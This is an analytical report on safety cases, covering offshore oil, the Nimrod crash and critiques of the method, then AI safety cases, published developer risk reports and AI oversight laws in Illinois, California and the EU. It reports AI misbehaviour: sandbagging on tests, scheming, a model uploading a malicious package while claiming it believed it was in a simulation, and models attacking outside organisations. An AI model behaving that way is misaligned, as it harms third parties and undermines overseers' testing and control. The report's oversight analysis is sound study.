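Leveson wrote that some industries using safety cases, including offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that Leveson's paper gives no source for this and that North Sea data do not support it. Even if the claim were true, it would be weak evidence against safety cases, since offshore drilling is inherently more dangerous than many other kinds of work.

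The evidence for the value of safety cases is "poor", according to Habli and colleagues, who research them. They add that most other safety methods also lack good evidence, and that the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. Some evidence suggests that writing a safety case helps a company find hazards. A 2003 review of research by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found that some organisations had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. But nobody has shown that safety cases prevent more accidents than spending the same money on inspections or better equipment would.

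### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod aircraft, drew up a safety case for it with a Ministry of Defence team. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books, the safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, found that it missed the aircraft's most important dangers.

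*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explains how the Nimrod safety case failed. It did not properly deal with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The people who flew and maintained Nimrods at RAF Kinloss had no part in preparing it, and few of them even knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, and the people working on the safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

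The Nimrod Review found similar problems in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote enormous documents in obscure language, partly to justify their fees, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that people had followed the procedure but seldom asked whether the argument was right. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London.

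Haddon-Cave still wanted the military to keep safety cases, and has called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the services write their own, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and make them shorter and easier to understand. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected the new name. His review also led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, which independently regulates defence aviation.

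Wilkinson considers the Nimrod a poor test of safety cases because its safety case was so badly flawed. This is partly fair, since the process lacked the kind of outside regulator that oversees offshore oil. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, and its safety case was still badly flawed. Besides independence, outside reviewers need enough expertise to find the serious hazards and enough authority to stop the project if nobody deals with them.

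### Leveson's criticism

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection is that making such an argument encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a pressure vessel is safe will look for tests that it passed, and may dismiss a report of a clogged valve as a minor exception. Readers of the finished argument may then adopt its author's way of thinking.

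Leveson (2014) argued in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, that a prescribed process avoids this bias because engineers who follow it don't choose which information to give the regulator. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf would not have the same bias. Another contributor to the list wrote in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment in both aircraft certification and safety-case proceedings.

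Leveson is right that a fixed list of tests makes it harder to omit an unfavorable result. But engineers still have to decide how serious a possible failure is and whether a test was realistic, and their hopes can influence those decisions too. So prescribed rules probably reduce the bias but don't remove it.

Wilkinson answers Leveson mainly by pointing to strong regulators. He writes that the British and Australian offshore systems depend on rigorously challenging each safety case, and that their regulators seem to have had higher status and better pay than American ones. HSE sent operators hundreds of notes in the early 1990s, which suggests that its assessors did not simply accept what they read. A regulator with too few experts would find it much harder to challenge a safety case, especially if the company knew far more about the technology.

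Companies can also look for evidence against their own claims. Haddon-Cave complained that people writing safety cases argued that equipment was safe when they should have examined why it might not be. Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers who developed GSN, warned that many organisations had people who could write a safety case but nobody with the skills to challenge one. A company could give one team the job of attacking the argument and publish its objections alongside the claims. Researchers have extended GSN so that engineers can include such objections in the diagram. In the pressure-vessel example, the maintenance worker's warning about residue would appear next to Goal 3, where a reviewer could see whether the engineers had answered it. This should help, but it may not be enough. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it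 extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Shorter safety cases would make errors easier to spot. Haddon-Cave has seen Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagrams several yards long, and warns that people find "false comfort in complexity". After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Cullen recommended that a railway's safety case should explain its methods and give references for the details, without reproducing them all. The details still have to be available, since an assessor can't check a relief valve's failure rate without seeing the tests. Companies may also keep adding material for fear that the regulator will reject a case with something missing. In Burger's 2019 review, ten years after Haddon-Cave's recommendations, people in the offshore industry were still complaining that safety cases were getting longer and harder to use.

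## Can a developer make a safety case for a general-purpose AI model?

A safety case has to describe how and where people will use the system. Engineers can do that in a sentence for a pressure vessel. A general-purpose model might draft a will or run commands on a hospital's server, and some of its users will try to misuse it. Since 2024, researchers have worked out how a developer could argue that such a model is safe from particular dangers, but nobody has yet shown how to argue convincingly that the model as a whole is safe.

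### The 2024 proposals

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, adapted methods that engineers use to analyse failures. They propose six steps:

1. Describe everything the developer wants to deploy, including the software and staff around the model, and the setting it will operate in.
2. Replace the vague claim that it won't cause a catastrophe with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
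3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who can retrain the model will obey the terms of service.
4. Divide the deployment into smaller systems, such as one agent and the program that monitors it.
5. Show that each of these is unlikely to cause one of the outcomes by itself.
6. Show that they are unlikely to cause one together.

The last step is necessary because a company may run millions of copies of a model, and a group of agents could do something that no single agent could.

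Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case from a frontier AI framework, which is a company's policy for all its models. A safety case covers one system and must also justify the policy. If a framework allows the release of any model that scores below a certain level on biology tests, the safety case must explain why a model below that level is safe enough. A developer that only shows it followed its framework has not made a safety case.

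Neither paper settles how much risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of deployment as a possible limit. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a one-year deployment, the first limit is 10,000 times higher than the second. If HSE's limit for industrial accidents is scaled in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, it comes to 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, which is 100 times lower than the first limit and 100 times higher than the second.

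### Inability, safeguards and dispositions

The simplest argument, which researchers call an inability argument, is that the model can't cause the harm even if someone removes all its safeguards. Testers try to make the model perform the tasks an attacker would need, and it fails. The developer must also show that the model will stay incapable while people are using it, even though users may connect it to tools the testers never tried.

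Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer can argue that safeguards prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, screening its answers and closing suspicious accounts. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument, a term that also covers restrictions meant to contain a model that is itself trying to cause harm. A team of testers attacks the safeguards, and the developer argues that real attackers would do no better. This is hard to show when a few dozen testers stand in for millions of users. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous material, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog.

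A developer can instead argue that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't, because of the dispositions it acquired in training. Researchers call this a trustworthiness argument. A developer who makes it has to account for rare inputs that cause a well-behaved model to misbehave. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 10 million. A test of 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding the failure, but if the public has 100 million conversations with the model each day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

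The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic described an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make this evidence more obvious, the model still took offensive actions. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's written reasoning will show whether it is treating a situation as a test.

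Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in turn as models become more powerful, and eventually to ask trusted AI advisers whether other systems are safe. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) likewise predicts that inability arguments, and then control arguments, will fail for sufficiently advanced models. The remaining arguments are the least developed. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

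### A cyberattack argument, link by link

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. They chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood argument for the models of the time. In simplified form, it looks like this:

- Claim 1: Deploying the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
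  - Claim 2: The model would not significantly help anyone carry out known kinds of attack, even without safeguards.
    - Claim 3: It can't help a technical person with no security training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
      - Claim 4: It scores below the apprentice's level on tests of finding flaws.
      - Claim 5: It scores below the apprentice's level on tests of exploiting them.
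      - Evidence for both: the test results, and an independent review of them
      - Assumption: The testers drew out the model's full ability.
    - Further claims like Claim 3, for other attackers, methods and targets
  - Claim 6: The model poses no risk of new kinds of attack.
    - Evidence: monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline

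The developer has to choose which attackers, methods and targets to include under Claim 2. Goemans and colleagues recommend choosing the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. That is reasonable for human attackers, but a model may fail at something a beginner finds easy and succeed at something experts find difficult. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know what to test. Claim 3 is only about skill, so it doesn't cover a model that teaches an expert nothing but could let that expert attack 500 companies in the time it used to take to attack five.

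Claims 4 and 5 rely on proxy tasks, exercises that testers use in place of real attacks. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. These are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. But a power company's network may be very different from a practice system, and a developer that is eager to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model performs badly on. The apprentice's score is also uncertain, because volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals would.

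Suppose there are 40 challenges for finding flaws. Apprentices using only internet search solve 16 on average, and the model solves 9, so Claim 4 seems true. Another team then gives the model better tools, lets it check its own work, and retrains it on examples of successful solutions. The model now solves 18, so Claim 4 is false. The first team's result depended on how well the team used the model, but the team mistook it for the limit of what the model could do.

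Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving their methods until further effort brings little gain. Even then, a hostile government might use a private database of software flaws to train the model better than the testers could. Setting the limit well below the apprentice's score would leave some margin for this. In the example, a limit of 8 would have stopped the release after the first test.

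The model might also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Retraining it on correct solutions should usually expose this, because a model would have difficulty resisting the training. But this method may fail if the solutions are poor examples for that model, or if what the model learns doesn't carry over to other tasks. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of that time were very unlikely to sandbag.

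A company can't test its model against attacks that nobody has thought of, so the evidence for Claim 6 consists of plans for responding to them. A new attack could cause harm before the company noticed it. Withdrawing a popular model would also be expensive, and a company that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them at all.

The inability argument is the easiest to test, but it fits weak models best. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic could hardly claim that the model lacked the ability to attack outside systems. Developers of the most capable models will therefore need to argue from safeguards or from their models' dispositions.

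### What the factory has that the developer lacks

The factory's engineers knew from their records that the heater control failed about once in ten years. A developer has no such record for a new model, and an older model's record may be misleading if the new one can do more. The engineers also had drawings and could calculate how much pressure a steel wall of a given thickness would withstand. A developer has all the model's weights but can't calculate from them how the model will behave.

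Unlike the factory's relief valve, an AI model's safeguards have to withstand people who look for ways around them and share the ones they find. Goemans and colleagues think the central difficulty may be knowing when the analysis is complete, since a model can be used for so many things and its workings are so obscure. The factory's operator faced a limited version of this problem when it had to consider whether there was a fourth serious hazard beyond the three it had listed.

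Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, expect the certainty required in nuclear power to be a particular challenge for traditional safety cases involving AI. They were discussing AI inside nuclear plants, where its uses are at least narrower than a public chatbot's.

An offshore safety case covers an installation for decades, but AI developers release new models every few months, which also leaves little time to prepare and review a safety case. When six specialists reviewed one published AI safety case in 2026, each spent about a day a week on it for three months. At that pace, a company could replace a model before reviewers finished assessing its safety case.

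### Estimating confidence and keeping the case current

Goemans and colleagues wrote their claims as if each were simply true or false, and suggested that later work assign probabilities to them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a fragment of the cyber argument with seven parts. If every part has to be true, and the doubts about them are independent, the probabilities multiply. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each part:

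0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 × 0.993 ≈ 0.95

With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole fragment would be only 48%. A full safety case has many more parts, and some are predictions about what attackers will do.

A developer could strengthen a safety case by giving separate arguments for the same claim. If two arguments are independent and each deserves 90% confidence, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But if both depend on the same tests, a mistake in the tests could undermine both.

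Barrett, Fox and colleagues also had language models simulate a panel of experts estimating probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be consistently wrong. The researchers found it hard to get credible numbers, though trying to get them exposed weaknesses in the argument, which is probably the best reason to make such estimates for now.

Buhl and colleagues would set in advance the conditions under which a safety case expires, because the model can change. In their example, the developer leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the tools around the model, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the original computation. The developer must prepare a new safety case once improvements exceed this margin.

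Other researchers want "dynamic" safety cases, which software would update using monitoring data. If users found a way past a safeguard, the software would immediately flag every claim that depended on that safeguard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the obstacles, including the volume of data, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically, and the lack of common standards. Monitoring also has to measure the right thing. A dynamic case built on Anthropic's classifiers would have been wrong for eleven months unless something else had detected the gap.

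Faster updates could also leave managers approving arguments they don't understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that safety cases once showed that their writers understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-written documents are weakening this connection. Haddon-Cave's "paper safety" came from consultants who wrote too much, and a language model can write far more than they did. The researchers propose that the person approving a release state what they do and don't understand, and take tests of whether they can explain, predict and challenge the argument. They have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

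### The charge from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not enough of the method. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. Most AI safety cases instead begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong.

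They want the safety case to start before training and continue until the company retires the model. To reduce the risk of biological weapons, a developer would first consider leaving dangerous material out of the training data. It would then add safeguards for any dangerous ability that remained, record the remaining risk, and name someone responsible for accepting it. The safety case would explain these decisions and the evidence for them. This approach is closer to choosing the factory's relief valve, and it would also cover dangers that arise before release, such as employees' use of an unfinished model.

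Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inadequate. Much of the AI work counts only catastrophes, often defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They question whether a fault in a model's goals should count as a hazard only when it could do that much damage. They also criticise the cyber template's claim about new kinds of attack because no argument connects the claim to the evidence. That argument is needed because having an emergency plan does not show that there is no risk of an emergency.

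Their most damaging point is that other hazardous industries' experience with safety cases is no reason to trust one from an AI developer that doesn't adopt those industries' methods. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues both cite that experience as a reason to use safety cases for AI.

Some of this criticism is unfair to the earlier papers. Buhl and colleagues mention that some safety cases begin before development, and Clymer and colleagues say their method could be adapted to decisions about training. Adopting the older methods in full would not prove that AI safety cases work either, because the evidence that safety cases work in the older industries is poor. AI developers also have a good reason to rely heavily on tests, because nobody can predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour as precisely as an aircraft engineer can predict how a thicker spar will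 affect the strength of a wing. Feakins and colleagues accept that many numerical methods may not transfer to AI, and that frontier AI lacks the statutes and industry standards that engineers in other fields use to set their requirements.

The criticism about timing is still right. A developer that starts its safety case a week before release has already spent most of its money and can only add safeguards or delay the release.

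### What developers have published

Google DeepMind has published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

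The six specialists who spent three months on a safety case were reviewing this one. Their findings appear in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). They praised its clear structure and the company's decision to publish it, but found serious gaps:

- It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition of their own.
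- It did not specify whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory.
- It covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- It did not rule out sandbagging.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both were accidents that nobody was trying to hide. They show that ordinary oversight can fail to stop one bad change in time, but not that a scheming model could avoid detection. The reviewers concluded that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

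They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. If it was research, some of the gaps are excusable. The argument was also more explicit than most of what developers have published about their models' safety. A typical system card contains many test results but doesn't explain why they show that the risk is acceptable.

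Anthropic has published more of this kind of material than Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risk, used to require an "affirmative case" once a model could automate enough AI research. The company would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. To practice for such duties, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report on Anthropic's summer 2025 models. They concluded that the risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

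In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold. But it admitted that this was becoming hard to establish and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026), so it published a sabotage risk report anyway.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* is organised much like a safety case. It claims that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests of Opus 4.6 found none, and that the model could not undermine those tests. The argument about the model's dispositions therefore depends on an inability argument, because good behaviour in tests means little if the model could have fooled the testers. As models become more capable, it will be harder to show that they cannot undermine tests, and the other evidence will become weaker too.

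METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. The review came out in March, a month after the report, when customers were already using the model.

Anthropic rewrote its policy later in February. In the original, the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The new version moved away from this promise and from fixed levels of safeguards, and introduced regular Risk Reports covering all the company's deployed models. A later amendment let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request outside reviews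 of these reports and approve the reviewers.

The first Risk Report set out to evaluate catastrophic risk in a few categories. One section argued, based partly on a survey of the company's staff, that Anthropic's models could not yet automate AI research. METR objected that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

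Anthropic has sometimes had to correct its claims. On 7 April 2026 it published its *Alignment Risk Update*, about an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. An outside reader would have had little chance of finding the error.

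Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report ran to 186 pages. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Models scored too well on the company's best task-based tests of automated research for the tests to rule much out. The report covered events only up to 15 July, and Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month now seemed a long delay.

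Anthropic's reports have much of what Buhl and colleagues ask for, including a defined scope and a chain of claims, each supported by evidence. But rating a risk as "low" does not show that it is low enough. The reports also leave out many risks, and no outsider has the power to reject them. A British offshore regulator can keep an installation out of service until it accepts the safety case, whereas METR can only publish its objections.

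According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt prefers risk reports to safety cases because he thinks writing a safety case harms people's reasoning. The August report gives his view some support because it could conclude that the risk had gone up, which would have been awkward in a document meant to prove that the models were safe. Leveson's worry about confirmation bias applies less to a report that can reach either conclusion. But a company that publishes only a risk estimate can leave out the hardest part, justifying the decision to release the model.

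Companies that build on these models have even less information to work with. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues imagined a robotics company that wanted a frontier model to write code for machines working alongside people. To argue that its robots were safe, the company would need a safety case for the model inside the coding tool. The researchers found that frontier developers do not currently make such safety cases available to customers.

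### Whether any law requires a safety case

No AI law in force in the United States, the European Union or East Asia requires a developer to make a full safety case for a general-purpose model. The EU Code of Practice comes closest with its Model Report, in which the developer argues that the risk is acceptable, but the Code is voluntary and the AI Office does not have to accept the report. Developers don't have to argue that the risks are acceptable in California's transparency reports.

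A large developer could bind itself by promising safety cases in the framework it publishes under SB 53, although it could later remove the promise.

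## How is a developer's compliance checked?

California can fine a large developer for skipping a safety test it promised in its frontier AI framework, but officials first have to find out that it did. The testing happens inside the company, and the company writes its own transparency report. Officials might learn of the lapse from an auditor, an outside tester, an employee who speaks up or documents they have demanded. They might also learn of it from an incident report, but by then the model may have hurt someone.

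### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which rely on documents developers write about themselves. The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly requires every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

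| | What SB 315 requires |
|---|---|
| Subject | Compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and false statements |
| Competence | Proven ability to do the audit, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
| Independence | Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result |
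| Access | All materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Report | Whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, the state of its internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest |
| Publication | Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state |

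The auditor can read test results that the public never sees, but the developer may forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. These rules help keep trade secrets and dangerous information from leaking, but they also make it harder for the auditor to support a finding that the developer disputes.

State officials get less information than the auditor because the developer can redact the report even when they request it. They might learn that a deviation occurred but not what it was. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, and the attorney general could presumably try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

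The audit also doesn't cover the Act's rules on incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are in other sections, so an auditor has no duty to check whether the company concealed an incident from the state or punished an employee for reporting one. A developer that skips the audit faces the Act's usual fines. A bad audit report doesn't itself lead to a fine, but the attorney general can sue if it reveals that the developer broke a promise in its framework.

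### What an auditor does not have to ask

A framework might require a company to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60% on a test of biological knowledge. If a new model scored 55% and the company released it without those safeguards, the company would have complied, provided the auditor confirmed that the test took place, that the score was 55% and that the right manager approved the release.

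A biologist judging whether the model is safe would want to know why the limit was 60%, whether the testers got the best performance out of the model, and how much a novice could do with its help. SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to consider any of this. The report's recommendations are about how the developer can better comply with Section 10.

Audit results will also be a poor way to compare developers, because each company writes its own promises. Still, an audit of this kind can reveal a skipped test, a backdated approval or a safeguard that is documented but not in use. Outsiders currently have little chance of discovering any of these.

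### Testing the model itself

An outside evaluation examines the model as well as the paperwork. The American state laws don't require one, so a company could simply report that no outsider took part. The EU's Code of Practice normally requires outside evaluators, but they depend on the company for access and time.

The European Commission has stronger powers. A regulation setting out how it evaluates general-purpose models, with help from independent experts, took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the Commission can request access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what its officials do. Otherwise a developer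 could study the Commission's tests and train its next model to pass them.

Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of a panel of independent scientists can issue an alert about a model, which allows the European Commission's AI Office to demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

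The AI Office may have too few staff to use these powers often. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

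### The AI Office's first demands for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Mätzler found the office's supervision before August very cooperative. The European Commission still describes informal technical discussions with companies as a "first tool of choice".

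Unlike those discussions, a formal request requires a company to answer. Article 91 of the AI Act requires the Commission to state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and the deadline. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores the request, the Commission can issue another and then fine the company for failing to reply. The Commission can also fine a company for a false answer.

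There were two sets of questions:

- Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with their advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.
- More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered its informal questions.

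Some coverage grouped the safety and copyright requests together. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that over 30 companies had received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, which could suggest that all of them had to answer the safety questions. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some providers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so a safety request was not an accusation.

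In October, the German news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had to provide information after their models attacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. It is unclear whether either company was among the August recipients. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open within the month.

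Officials can learn a lot by questioning a company, but mainly about subjects they already know to ask about. A company can also truthfully answer that it has a monitoring system without mentioning that the system failed for eleven months. To find that out, officials would need a more precise question, a technical inspection or a tip from an insider.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports can alert officials to something they did not know to ask about. Illinois requires developers to submit reports and must also let members of the public do so. Officials must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the annual summary, which starts in 2029, will be anonymous. An outsider who knew of an incident would therefore struggle to check whether the company had reported it.

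Employees may know about a broken promise long before it causes an incident. SB 53 and the Illinois Act protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to that list. To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

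Neither Act protects an employee who goes to a newspaper. The definition of a covered employee also leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as a salesperson who learns that a customer has a version of the model without safeguards. Employees outside that definition must rely on general whistleblower laws, which Illinois expressly preserves.

Large developers in both states must also run an internal channel where employees can make reports anonymously. They must give monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. In Illinois, a director or officer accused in a report doesn't receive it.

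California's SB 53 lets an employee sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The Illinois Act creates no new right to sue, and its list of finable violations omits retaliation, so an Illinois employee would have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act.

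The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and job applicants, whether or not they work on safety. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The software company that sold the bookkeeping firm its agent could use that channel to complain about the model's developer.

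### Have developers kept their promises?

The evidence so far comes mostly from outsiders reading what companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the Biden administration. It used a detailed rubric for each commitment and gave credit for publicly documented behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

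Those zeros may exaggerate the problem, since a company can guard its weights well and say nothing about it. A high score may hide a problem, since a company can get credit for describing a precaution that its staff ignore. The study is better evidence that the public could not check the promises than that companies had broken them. It also concerned voluntary commitments, and companies may take a promise more seriously when they can be fined for breaking it.

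The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high". The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

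That dispute was about the meaning of a published sentence, so nobody needed secret documents for it. An auditor would also have to decide what the sentence meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same with frameworks would encourage developers to write clearly. But SB 53 doesn't tell courts to do this, and they may hesitate to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule.

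### Auditors whom the developer pays

Under SB 315, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor and can hire a different firm the following year. The Act forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has an incentive to report favorably. The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have spent decades developing such standards for company accounts, but no equivalent set exists for frontier AI safety.

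Financial auditing has had the same conflict of interest for much longer. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the following year after its accounts proved badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to register and inspect auditors of listed companies, banning many kinds of consulting for audit clients, and requiring audit firms to replace the partner in charge every five years. SB 315 contains none of these measures, though its ban on financial interests might cover some consulting contracts.

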